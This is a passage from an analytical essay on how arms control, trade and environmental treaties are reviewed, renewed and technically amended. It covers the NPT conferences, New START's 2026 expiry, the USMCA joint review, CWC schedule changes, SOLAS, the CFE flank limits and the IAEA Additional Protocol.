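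*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) argues that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue and that reviews should not focus on such issues. Viet's account only partly supports this argument, since Viet called the sentence on Iran "a very important reason" for the impasse but said that other sections also caused difficulties. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the treaty's three main subjects. A narrower agenda might have saved the 2026 document but would probably have left those divisions in place.

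The failure did not end anyone's legal duties. If the treaty had needed renewal by consensus in 2026, the quarrel between Iran and the United States could have ended it for all 191 parties. But permanent duties have not kept inspectors working everywhere. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran, still a party, had not let the IAEA into the sites the United States bombed in June 2025. North Korea announced its exit in 2003. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", and several analysts believe the treaty has lost legitimacy. This is plausible but hard to measure while nearly every state remains a member.

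### New START

The United States and Russia signed the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) in April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) explains that Article XIV set a term of ten years and allowed one extension of five. After that, the two governments could keep the limits only by making a new agreement.

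The first START treaty and its inspections lapsed in December 2009, before its replacement was ready, and the United States and Russia went fourteen months without a treaty that let them inspect each other's strategic forces. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded US nuclear forces, told Congress during that gap that without a new treaty the United States would have "no insight into what they're doing".

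According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side could carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were for bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors picked one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles, the cones that each protect one warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. The host could cover the cones to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. The other eight were for sites that held only non-deployed missiles, launchers or bombers. The two sides also exchanged data on their forces, gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier, and notified each other of movements. Russia, for instance, had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the Votkinsk factory.

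*The Aftermath* (2026), an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, recounts that in late 2020, as New START's initial ten-year term was ending, the Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia would accept new verification measures and a freeze on warheads. Russia refused. After taking office, Joe Biden agreed to the full five-year extension on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired. The expiry date had given the United States an opportunity to demand tighter verification, but Biden preferred keeping the existing terms to losing the treaty.

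The United States and Russia agreed to halt New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia was then able to prolong the halt on its own by rejecting American efforts to restart inspections in the second half of 2022. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. He demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that Britain and France join arms control talks. Russia stopped its data exchanges and notifications but promised to stay within the treaty's main limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections.

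| Period | On-site inspections | Data exchanges under the treaty | Limits on weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 to early 2020 | Up to 18 a year for each side | Running | Both sides met them by the deadline of February 2018 |
| 2020 to February 2023 | Halted by agreement; Russia refused a restart in 2022 | Running | In force |
| February 2023 to February 2026 | None | Russia stopped, then the United States | In force, and Russia promised to observe them |
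| Since 5 February 2026 | None | None | None |

When New START expired on 5 February 2026, the United States and Russia had not inspected each other's bases for nearly six years. US officials found no large Russian breach of the limits in that time, but they could not confirm that Russia was obeying the warhead limit. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia may have exceeded that limit by a small number during parts of 2024. FAS points out that this judgement came from satellites and other intelligence. Such sources can probably reveal a large build-up, but they are a poor substitute for counting the warheads on a missile.

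On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's "central quantitative restrictions" for one year after expiry if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections. Donald Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. In January 2026 he told the *New York Times* that if the treaty expired, it expired, and that he wanted a better one that included China.

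American specialists disagreed about what a year of unverified limits would have been worth. Some of those interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) saw no use in them. One of the interviewees, Michael Elliott, who represented the US military in the New START negotiations, warned that intelligence estimates become less precise when inspections end, and that commanders then ask for more weapons. But both countries had planned their forces on the assumption that the other would respect the limits. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the two arsenals could nearly double if each side loaded its missiles and bombers to the maximum, although it considers this highly unlikely. Unverified limits would have given each government some reason to wait before adding weapons. Intelligence might well have exposed a large violation, but suspicions about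 a small one would have been hard to settle without inspections.

The expiry also allowed each side to reconsider limits set in 2010. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told CFR that those limits were outdated because China's arsenal was growing fast, and he favoured a modest increase in deployed warheads. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, saw no reason why Russia and China would not respond with increases of their own.

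The parties have not replaced the treaty. FAS cites reports that overnight talks were held just before it lapsed on observing the limits for longer, but neither president had approved an arrangement. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of the first six months without the treaty, found that the two governments were not in dialogue and that Moscow did not want to make further proposals. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), their declaration gave no timetable and did not mention negotiations on a three-way treaty. China has always rejected such negotiations, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'.

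An unlimited term would probably not have kept the inspections going, because Russia ended them over Ukraine while the treaty still had years to run. It might have preserved the limits, since either government would have had to withdraw openly to escape them instead of waiting for the treaty to expire. The two sides could also have resumed inspections under the existing rules.

### The North American trade agreement

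The USMCA replaced NAFTA on 1 July 2020. During the negotiations, the first Trump administration proposed that the agreement end after five years unless the parties renewed it. The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026) records the arguments. A US trade official argued that agreements go out of date and that governments need political pressure to revise them. Canada and Mexico objected that a five-year sunset would discourage investment, and members of Congress had similar worries about a mandatory review. The three governments settled on a sixteen-year term with a review after six years, the first clause of this kind in any US free trade agreement. Robert Lighthizer, then the US Trade Representative, later defended the compromise because it gave Congress more oversight than an "eternal" agreement would.

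Article 34.7, reproduced in International Trade Administration's *Final Provisions* (2023), ends the agreement on 1 July 2036 unless all three countries choose a new 16-year term. On the agreement's sixth anniversary, a commission of their trade ministers meets to review how it is working. Any country may send recommendations at least a month beforehand, and each head of government is to confirm in writing whether their country wishes to extend the agreement. If all three wish to, it continues for another 16 years, and the next review takes place within six years.

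If any of the three parties does not confirm that it wishes to extend the agreement, the ministers must hold a review every year for the rest of the term. The three leaders can still extend the agreement at any time before it expires by confirming in writing that they wish to. The parties may also amend the text by unanimous agreement, and any of them may withdraw on six months' notice.

The first review took place online on 1 July 2026. Canada and Mexico supported an extension, but the United States "did not agree to renew the USMCA in its current form", according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026). *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026), a briefing by the law firm White & Case, explains that the agreement remains in force and the refusal only started the annual reviews. Tariff preferences, investment protections and dispute settlement all continue as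 before. If nobody changes course, the three countries will keep trading under the same rules until 2036.

The United States has since negotiated with its partners one at a time. It held a third round with Mexico in July, on subjects including cars, steel, farming and labour. Relations with Canada got worse. According to The Rio Times' *US-Canada Tariff Talks Face a 50% Deadline* (2026), Trump signed orders on 20 July adding a 50 per cent duty to listed Canadian goods, and talks collapsed a month later. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, accused Canada of walking away from a nearly finished deal. Prime Minister Mark Carney blamed late American demands that would have limited Canada's trade deals with other countries. The two governments had signed nothing by 2 December, and Trump was threatening to raise tariffs on Canadian cars, parts and steel to 50 per cent on 1 January 2027.

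On 4 December Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said she hoped to conclude a deal on US tariffs at a summit in Miami later that month. She insisted that the deal would stay separate from the USMCA review, which had to involve all three countries (The Rio Times, *Mexico Tariff Deal Won't Replace Trade Pact*, 2026). The US Trade Representative's office opened a public consultation on 2 October to prepare for the 2027 review meeting (Schwesig and Scharf, *Managing Tariff Risk As USMCA Enters Annual Review*, 2026).

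### Useful updating or permanent leverage

Supporters of the clause say that it makes governments keep an agreement current. Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026) bases this argument on the history of NAFTA, which Congress largely ignored between disputes while voters grew hostile to it. By 2016 both main US presidential candidates wanted to renegotiate it. A regular review would oblige governments to defend the agreement in public and fix it in small steps. The first review partly achieved this. The US government took public comments, held three days of hearings and consulted Congress, and the ministers met on the required day.

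The review led to few corrections to the agreement, however. Brookings lists several subjects that were ready for discussion, including digital trade, critical minerals and dispute settlement, but the governments gave much of their attention to US tariffs, border security, fentanyl and migration. All three parties must agree to an amendment, and by early December they had not agreed on a revised text or an extension. NAFTA also weakens the case for review clauses, because it had none and the same three governments still replaced it. Governments can clearly revise an old agreement without a review, though a review may bring changes sooner, since replacing NAFTA took until 2020.

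Critics expect the strongest party to use the reviews to extract concessions. Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026) warns that the United States could use the annual meetings to press for changes on digital trade or on parts from countries such as China. All three governments have the same right to refuse an extension, but a refusal would hurt Canada and Mexico more. They send most of their exports to the United States, so a company deciding where to build a factory has more reason to worry about Canadian or Mexican access to the American market than about the reverse. Refusing would also do the United States little immediate harm, because every current benefit would stay in place for ten years, whereas giving notice of withdrawal would raise American companies' costs within six months.

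Fearon's model of two states holding out for different deals suggests why this could last. In his example, cutting each state's yearly loss from having no agreement from 5 to 1 would raise the average delay from one year to five. Article 34.7 keeps that loss low by keeping the agreement in force while the parties argue. The model has no final deadline, so it fits the early years of the annual reviews better than the last ones, when the approaching 2036 deadline would put pressure on Washington as well.

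The critics probably overstate how much of the American advantage comes from the clause. The 50 per cent duties apply even to Canadian goods that meet all the USMCA's rules, and Trump imposed them under a US statute of 1930. If the agreement had been permanent, he could still have imposed them, and the United States would still have had the right to withdraw. The leverage also need not be permanent, since an extension would put the next review up to six years away. On the evidence of one review, the clause has given the United States a regular occasion to use power it mostly gets from elsewhere, and has not yet led to an updated agreement. If all three countries accepted a revised text in 2027 or 2028, that would be good reason to reconsider this assessment.

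Brookings proposes that committees prepare technical changes between reviews, and that governments settle tariffs and migration in other forums. Goodman's advice on the NPT is similar. Both proposals would help governments that already want to cooperate. But if a decision needs everyone's consent, any party can still demand something unrelated in return for its own, whatever is on the agenda.

The voting rule for renewal matters as much as the date. In 1995 a majority could have extended the NPT over the minority's objections, so no single government could threaten to end it, though governments with doubts about extension still won concessions. The USMCA will continue past 2036 only if all three leaders agree, so any one of them can block its renewal. In a two-party agreement such as New START, no majority can overrule a reluctant government, and either party can end the agreement by declining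 to renew it.

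## Changing technical rules without amending the treaty

Reviews and expiry dates reopen the main terms of an agreement, but many verification problems are narrower. A laboratory may develop a nerve agent that is not on any list, or inspectors may want to use a measuring device invented after negotiators wrote the rules. If every such problem required an amendment and a vote in each parliament, the rules would fall years behind. Negotiators therefore often divide agreements into articles, which the parties can change only by amendment, and technical annexes, which they can change by a simpler procedure.

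New START had a main text of sixteen articles, a protocol with definitions and verification procedures, and technical annexes, according to the Arms Control Association. Its rules even listed flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape" among the items inspectors could bring, CFR notes. Changing details this small should not require a vote in the US Senate.

Many agreements lack such procedures. In *A springboard or a safeguard?*, Laurens examined 1,137 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015. About 55 per cent set out how to amend the agreement or add instruments to it. A quarter had none of the tools for adaptation she looked for, which also included monitoring, outside advice and joint bodies. She found that governments with less in common tended to make their agreements more adaptable, apparently as protection against partners they did not fully trust. Her data do not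 show whether governments later used these provisions.

A simplified procedure spares the parties ratification, but it does not resolve their disagreements. In the earlier example of A and B, raising the number of inspections from ten to twenty would have left B worse off by 1 a year. B's delegates would refuse that change in a technical committee for the same reason B's government would refuse it as an amendment. Negotiators therefore have to decide which matters a simplified procedure covers and whether a majority can overrule a state like B.

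### Updating the list of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties. It bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but inspectors need to know which chemicals and factories to check, so an annex sorts chemicals into three schedules. The strictest declaration and inspection rules apply to Schedule 1. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the inspections. All parties meet each year in its Conference, and 41 sit on its Executive Council.

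Article XV of the convention contains both routes for changing the rules. Any party may propose an amendment, but a special conference considers it only if at least a third of the parties support this within 30 days. To pass, the amendment needs votes in favour from a majority of all parties and no votes against. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify it, so any one of them can block it by failing to do so. The amendment binds all parties, including those that abstained, 30 days after the last of these ratifications.

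Any party may also propose a technical change to an annex, which goes through these steps:

1. The Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, evaluates the proposal within 60 days of receiving it.
2. The Executive Council recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of receipt.
3. The parties have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands.
4. If any party objects, the full Conference decides at its next session.
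5. An approved change binds all parties 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or the Conference chooses another period.

A change takes about a year if no party objects. If a party objects, the Conference first seeks consensus and, failing that, can decide by a two-thirds majority under the convention's general voting rules, so a single objector can delay a change but not veto it. No party has to ratify the result, as the Director-General confirmed in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019).

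The parties may use the quick route only for administrative or technical matters, although every change to the list of chemicals goes through it. They cannot use it to change the rules on challenge inspections, which any party can request at a site it finds suspicious, or the main rules on protecting confidential information. Each government kept its veto over these rules because accepting inspectors under them risks exposing military or commercial secrets.

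The first changes to the Verification Annex were modest. One, listed in the official Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad, 2006), let laboratories ship tiny amounts of the shellfish poison saxitoxin for medical tests without waiting 30 days after notifying the OPCW. Another helped Libya, which joined in February 2004 and wanted to turn a former chemical weapons plant into a factory for vaccines and medicines. The annex had allowed such conversions only until 29 April 2003. The Council recommended a new deadline for late joiners, partly to encourage more states to join (OPCW, 2004). The change was in force by January 2005, three months after that recommendation (OPCW, 2005). Inspectors were to check the plant during the conversion and for ten years afterwards, so other governments had little reason to fear that Libya would misuse it.

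Adding chemicals to the schedules proved harder. In March 2018 attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. They used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. The convention already banned its use as a weapon, but Novichoks were not on the schedules, so the rules for declaring scheduled chemicals did not cover them.

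On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1, according to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The Executive Council approved the proposal 90 days later, on 14 January 2019. Arms Control Today reports that the Council acted by consensus, although Russia reportedly dissociated itself from the decision. Russia had made a rival proposal to add five families. Many delegations accepted four of them but doubted that the fifth met the criteria, and the Council voted the proposal down in February.

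CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019) records that on 9 April, a few days before the deadline, Russia objected to the Western proposal and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian one. Both proposals therefore went to the full Conference. *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019) reports that the Russian Foreign Ministry called the Western proposal scientifically substandard and suggested treating the two proposals as a package. Britain's ambassador called the objection a cynical attempt to weaken the OPCW.

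Russia also identified a gap in the procedure. Article XV covers recommendations to adopt or reject a proposal. In a paper circulated by the OPCW (2019), Russia argued that the Council's vote against adopting its proposal was not a recommendation to reject it. If Russia was right, the other parties had no recommendation to object to, and the article did not specify what should happen next.

The two sides never had to settle that point. Russia revised its fifth family of chemicals, and the United States and Britain welcomed the revision. CWC Coalition's *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) reports that the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, with "one fall of the gavel". Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* notes that Russia changed its position after the others accepted its additions, and that the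 decision was the first update to the list since the convention began.

The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). That was almost 20 months after the first proposal. Without the objections, the Western proposal would have taken effect around October 2019, so Russia delayed it by about eight months.

Supporters of the Western proposal could have tried to outvote Russia. But they had already forced a vote in June 2018 to let the OPCW identify the users of chemical weapons, and the CWC Coalition reports that this was politically damaging. Accepting a revised Russian proposal was easier for them, because both proposals covered the Salisbury agent. The listing also applied equally to every country, and no government claimed a right to make Novichoks, so none could openly complain that the new rules put it at a disadvantage.

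### Binding a minority

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits the production and consumption of these chemicals. Its parties can tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers by adopting an "adjustment", based on scientific, technical and economic assessments. The secretariat must send the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must seek consensus, but as a last resort they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after formal notification and binds every party, including those that voted against it.

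The original rule required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave the largest consumers a blocking vote. Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) replaced this with the present double majority, which gave developing countries a collective veto over changes that could bind them without ratification. The same amendment set up a fund to pay developing countries' agreed extra costs and gave them ten more years to comply.

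As signed in 1987, the Montreal Protocol would have halved consumption of CFCs, a group of chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the late 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 instead required rich countries to end nearly all consumption by 1996. In practice, the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, so it is unclear how a large producer would react to being outvoted. The possibility of a vote may still have made holdouts more willing to compromise.

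The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted adjustments on 7 December 1995, and most of them took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not damage the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. It entered into force on 1 January 2019. By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, so the new limits did not yet bind the other 22.

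### Silence as consent

Under the 1960 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the parties had accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none entered into force. Most governments never completed the paperwork, though they did not oppose the new rules.

Article VIII of the 1974 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) reversed the default for most of the technical annex, so that changes take effect unless enough parties object. Any party can propose a change, and a committee of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, can adopt it by a two-thirds majority of those voting. Governments then normally have two years to object, and never less than one. The change fails if more than a third of the parties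 object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the objection period ends, for every party that has not objected. Changes to the articles still need express acceptance by two thirds of the parties.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used tacit acceptance to require security plans for ships and ports and to let port officials check foreign ships' security certificates. They adopted the rules in December 2002, and the rules took effect on 1 July 2004. The procedure can therefore bring new checks into force less than two years after adoption, at least where most governments want them.

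This approach is harder to apply to arms agreements. If a state rejects a shipping rule, the others can adopt it without that state and still get safer ships. In an arms agreement, the state most likely to object to a new inspection rule may be the one the others most want to inspect, and the rule is of little use to them if that state can opt out.

| Procedure | What can block a change | Time to take effect | Whom it binds |
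|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons: amendment | One vote against, or one supporter that does not ratify | No set limit | All parties |
| Chemical weapons: technical change | More than a third of those voting in the Conference, if any party objects | About a year without objections | All parties |
| Ozone: adjustment | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group of countries | Usually about six months after notification | All parties |
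| Ozone: amendment | Too few ratifications | Often years | Only states that ratify |
| SOLAS: tacit acceptance | Objections from more than a third of parties, or from half of world tonnage | Usually at least 18 months after adoption | All parties except objectors |

### Consultative commissions

The United States and the Soviet Union gave standing commissions the power to settle details by agreement, since neither country could outvote the other. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned intermediate-range missiles, had a Special Verification Commission. START I, signed in 1991, had a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START had a Bilateral Consultative Commission. Either government could raise a problem, and any solution they both accepted was binding without ratification.

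The INF commission could agree on measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness", which the treaty's protocols on procedures did not class as amendments. START I and New START set a clearer limit by letting their commissions change the protocols and annexes only if the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". The commissions could revise an inspection procedure or a list of equipment, but not New START's limit of 1,550 warheads. Raising New START's yearly quota of 18 inspections would almost certainly have needed an amendment too, since each side would have had to accept more visits.

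One of the INF commission's main results was a memorandum on verification, signed on 21 December 1989. The treaty let American inspectors scan missile containers leaving the Votkinsk factory, but the two governments still had to agree on how the scanner would work and what the inspectors could see. They settled these technical details about eighteen months after it took effect, without sending the treaty back to their legislatures.

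New START required each side to share flight data from up to five missile tests a year. The two governments agreed on the exchanges through the treaty's commission. Because the treaty set a range, they could choose a figure within it each year without changing either side's basic obligations. This approach only works if negotiators can predict roughly how much a number will need to change.

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US team that negotiated New START, told CFR that disagreements over technical details are inevitable however carefully negotiators write the rules, and called the commission "an all-important mechanism". But the commission never resolved a Russian complaint that the United States had converted some bombers and submarine launch tubes in ways Russia could not verify. In November 2022 Russia postponed a Cairo session on restarting inspections, and the commission did not meet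 again. The governments kept most of its work confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it succeeded. Its record suggests that a commission can solve technical problems when governments want to keep inspecting each other, but helps little once one of them wants to stop.

### When a change shifts the balance

The saxitoxin exemption, the Libyan conversion and the rules for the Votkinsk scanner gave no party a clear advantage over a rival, and changes of that kind are much easier to make by a simplified route. The parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) faced a harder problem, because Russia wanted to move more weapons close to states that feared it.

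Besides its overall caps, the treaty set lower limits for Europe's northern and southern edges, known as the flanks, to stop the Soviet Union from massing forces near countries such as Norway and Turkey. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states divided its quotas, and the flank limits restricted where Russia could put forces on its own territory. Russia began asking for relief from the limits in 1993. In December 1994 it sent troops into Chechnya, inside the southern flank, and it exceeded the limits when they became binding in November 1995.

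The treaty's commission, the Joint Consultative Group, could approve only minor administrative or technical improvements by itself. Allowing extra tanks near Turkey went beyond that, so all 30 parties had to approve the change. On 31 May 1996, at the treaty's first review conference, they agreed to make the flank zone smaller while keeping Russia's limits within it the same. A second, looser set of limits would apply to the whole original zone from 31 May 1999.

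| Russian weapons | Limit in the old flank zone before 1996 | Limit in the smaller zone | Limit in the whole old zone from 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,800 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 1,380 | 1,380 | 3,700 |
| Artillery | 1,680 | 1,680 | 2,400 |

In return, Russia agreed to report data on its forces more often and to accept up to ten extra inspections a year in the areas removed from the zone. It also accepted separate caps on armoured combat vehicles in several of these areas, including Pskov, which borders Estonia and Latvia. The agreement entered into force in May 1997, after every party had approved it.

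Inspections could warn Russia's neighbours of a build-up but could not stop one. They were therefore better compensation for Norway and Turkey, which had NATO allies to help them respond, than for Georgia, Azerbaijan, Ukraine and Moldova. Those four also worried that Russia would use the agreement's wording on temporary deployments to justify keeping troops on their territory. NATO governments had other reasons to accept the deal, since they wanted to save the treaty and were preparing to admit new members over Russian objections. The case shows that governments can trade looser limits for more verification, but it does not show that the added verification made up for the looser limits. Russia exceeded the flank limits again in 1999, during its second war in Chechnya.

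The adapted treaty of November 1999, which set national limits, went further. It raised Russia's flank limit for armoured combat vehicles to 2,140 and provided for more inspections. All 30 governments signed it, so each presumably thought the terms acceptable. But at the same summit Russia also promised to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova, and NATO members refused to ratify the adapted treaty until it had done so. Russia maintained that the withdrawals and ratification were separate matters. Only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine ratified the adapted text, and in December 2007 Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty.

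The 1996 agreement included both the concessions to Russia and the inspections that the other parties wanted in return. In 1999, NATO governments made their ratification depend on troop withdrawals that the adapted treaty did not require, and Russia never completed them. If a change shifts the balance of advantage, the deal is probably more likely to hold if the compensation is in the same document and takes effect at the same time.

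## Adding inspection rights to an agreement already in force

A consultative commission can change how inspectors use their existing access, but it can rarely give them access to new places. The IAEA needed such access after inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while passing its regular inspections. The IAEA gained some new rights by reading existing agreements more broadly, and others by exchanging letters with individual governments. The most intrusive rights required a new protocol, which each state could accept or refuse. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, also tried to negotiate a protocol to add them but failed to agree on one.

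### From single facilities to whole countries

The IAEA's statute lets a state ask for nuclear safeguards on its own activities. In *Safeguards*, Fischer, a former senior IAEA official, recalls how unlikely it once seemed that any nation would do so. In the early decades, inspectors mostly went where a country selling a reactor had required the buyer to accept inspections of it. In 1965 the IAEA set out rules for such agreements in a document called INFCIRC/66. Inspectors could check the reactor, its fuel and any plutonium it produced, but they had no right to enter a second reactor that the buyer had built itself.

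This left large gaps. Canada had supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s without requiring IAEA inspections, and India used plutonium from the reactor in a nuclear explosion in 1974. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, still have INFCIRC/66-type agreements.

The NPT required its non-nuclear members to accept much wider coverage, and IAEA members negotiated a model agreement for them, INFCIRC/153, in 1970 and 1971. According to an IAEA statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, this "comprehensive" agreement gives the IAEA both the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities.

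The state keeps accounts of its material, and inspectors check them. If a fuel plant reports that it began the year with 500 kilograms of enriched uranium, received 200 and shipped 300, inspectors should find 400 kilograms, within the margin of measurement error. A larger gap would suggest diversion. Between visits, seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved the material. The method works well for declared material but reveals nothing about a plant missing from the accounts.

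On routine visits, inspectors went only to agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere if a state's information was inadequate. However, *International Safeguards*, a set of university course notes, describes strong political pressure on inspectors not to ask about anything beyond the declared material. Inspectors also planned their work one facility at a time, which Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) trace to the original design of the system.

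West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries had bargained for these limits. They feared that inspections would expose trade secrets and burden their nuclear industries, while competitors in the five nuclear-weapon states faced no inspections. To address this unequal treatment, the United States and Britain offered to open civilian plants to inspectors, and the other three states later made offers of their own.

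### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors regularly accounted for the material it declared. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access. In mid-1991 Iraq obstructed an inspection team looking for equipment it had moved from Tarmiya, an undeclared enrichment site, to an army barracks. The IAEA's Director General flew to Baghdad to protest, and on 7 July Iraq declared programmes to convert and enrich uranium.

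*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol* records that Iraq had done some of its secret work at inspected sites, in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The IAEA could have applied its rules better, but the main weaknesses were in the rules themselves.

In North Korea, unlike in Iraq, inspectors found the problem themselves, but they could not resolve it without the government's cooperation. North Korea's comprehensive agreement took effect in 1992, and inspectors soon found that its declaration of plutonium did not match their own analysis. In 1993 the government refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. The IAEA later listed Iraq and North Korea as the two known cases in which states had not met their obligations.

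The IAEA started with the rights it could claim without new consent. In 1992 its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, reaffirmed that comprehensive agreements also covered undeclared material. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* defends this reading as what the negotiators intended. The decision took effect at once because no state had to ratify it. But a Board vote does not amount to agreement among all the parties, so the reading remained open to challenge. *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, from the Arms Control Association, describes how some governments disputed it two decades later, after the IAEA explained its plans for evaluating each state as a whole.

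In 1993 the Board began a broader review called Programme 93+2, which the IAEA hoped to finish in two years. According to the Acronym Institute, the main lesson of earlier failures was that inspectors could not always rely on states to declare their activities accurately. The Board decided that existing agreements already authorised some remedies, such as wiping surfaces at inspected sites to look for traces of enriched uranium. PNNL, a US government laboratory, explains that other measures required a new legal instrument. The Board approved this instrument, the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), in May 1997.

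Each state concludes its own protocol with the IAEA. James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes its aim as a more complete picture of a state's nuclear programme, including possible undeclared activities. The protocol adds:

- declarations about uranium mines, research, exports of specialised equipment, and factories that make parts for enrichment plants;
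- access to any building on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if inspectors are already there;
- access to other places the state has declared, and the right to request environmental samples from places it has not.

A workshop that makes centrifuge rotors, for example, may contain no uranium, so a comprehensive agreement does not require the state to declare it. Under the protocol the state must declare the workshop, and inspectors can ask to visit. If intelligence later reveals an undeclared workshop, the omission is itself evidence of a violation, even if nobody has found any uranium.

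Governments were willing to negotiate these rights because of Iraq's deception, but the protocol also contains concessions to the states that accept it. Inspectors may not check the new declarations mechanically or systematically, and a host can cover equipment or restrict their route to protect commercial and military secrets. The IAEA can also reduce routine inspections of declared material once it has concluded that a state has no undeclared activities. All five nuclear-weapon states accepted versions of the protocol with fewer obligations. Some exporters also pressed states to accept it. Australia, for example, made the protocol a condition for non-nuclear-weapon states buying its uranium.

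The negotiators also included a simpler way to make technical changes. The Board can revise the lists of activities and equipment that states must declare, on the advice of a working group of experts, and the revision takes effect four months later.

Mayhew (2023) classes the protocol as a reaction to Iraq and finds that much of the development of nuclear safeguards has also been a reaction to events. Before 1991, anyone who proposed access to undeclared sites would have had to persuade governments to accept a burden to prevent a violation that was only hypothetical.

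At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons, or 73 per cent, had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force. Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan had neither.

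Some states took far longer than others to bring their protocols into force, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*. Australia signed in September 1997 and brought its protocol into force that December. Armenia signed six days after Australia but did not bring its protocol into force until June 2004. The Board approved Algeria's protocol in 2004, but Algeria signed only in 2018 and had still not brought it into force at the end of 2024.

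### The case against joining

Brazil enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, so its refusal to accept the Additional Protocol matters more than a refusal by a country with no reactors. Brazil argues that the protocol is voluntary. Hiroshima for Peace reports that it also opposes making the protocol a standard for the IAEA's system. Brazil accepted comprehensive inspections in a 1991 agreement with Argentina and the IAEA, and other states cannot add to that obligation without its consent.

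Brazil also objects that the bargain is unfair. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states had made progress on disarmament. Brazil points out that its constitution allows only peaceful nuclear activities, and that a joint agency with Argentina already inspects its facilities alongside the IAEA. It has commercial secrets to protect as well. In 2004 it placed panels around the centrifuges at its Resende plant, and the IAEA eventually accepted an arrangement that kept the centrifuges largely hidden.

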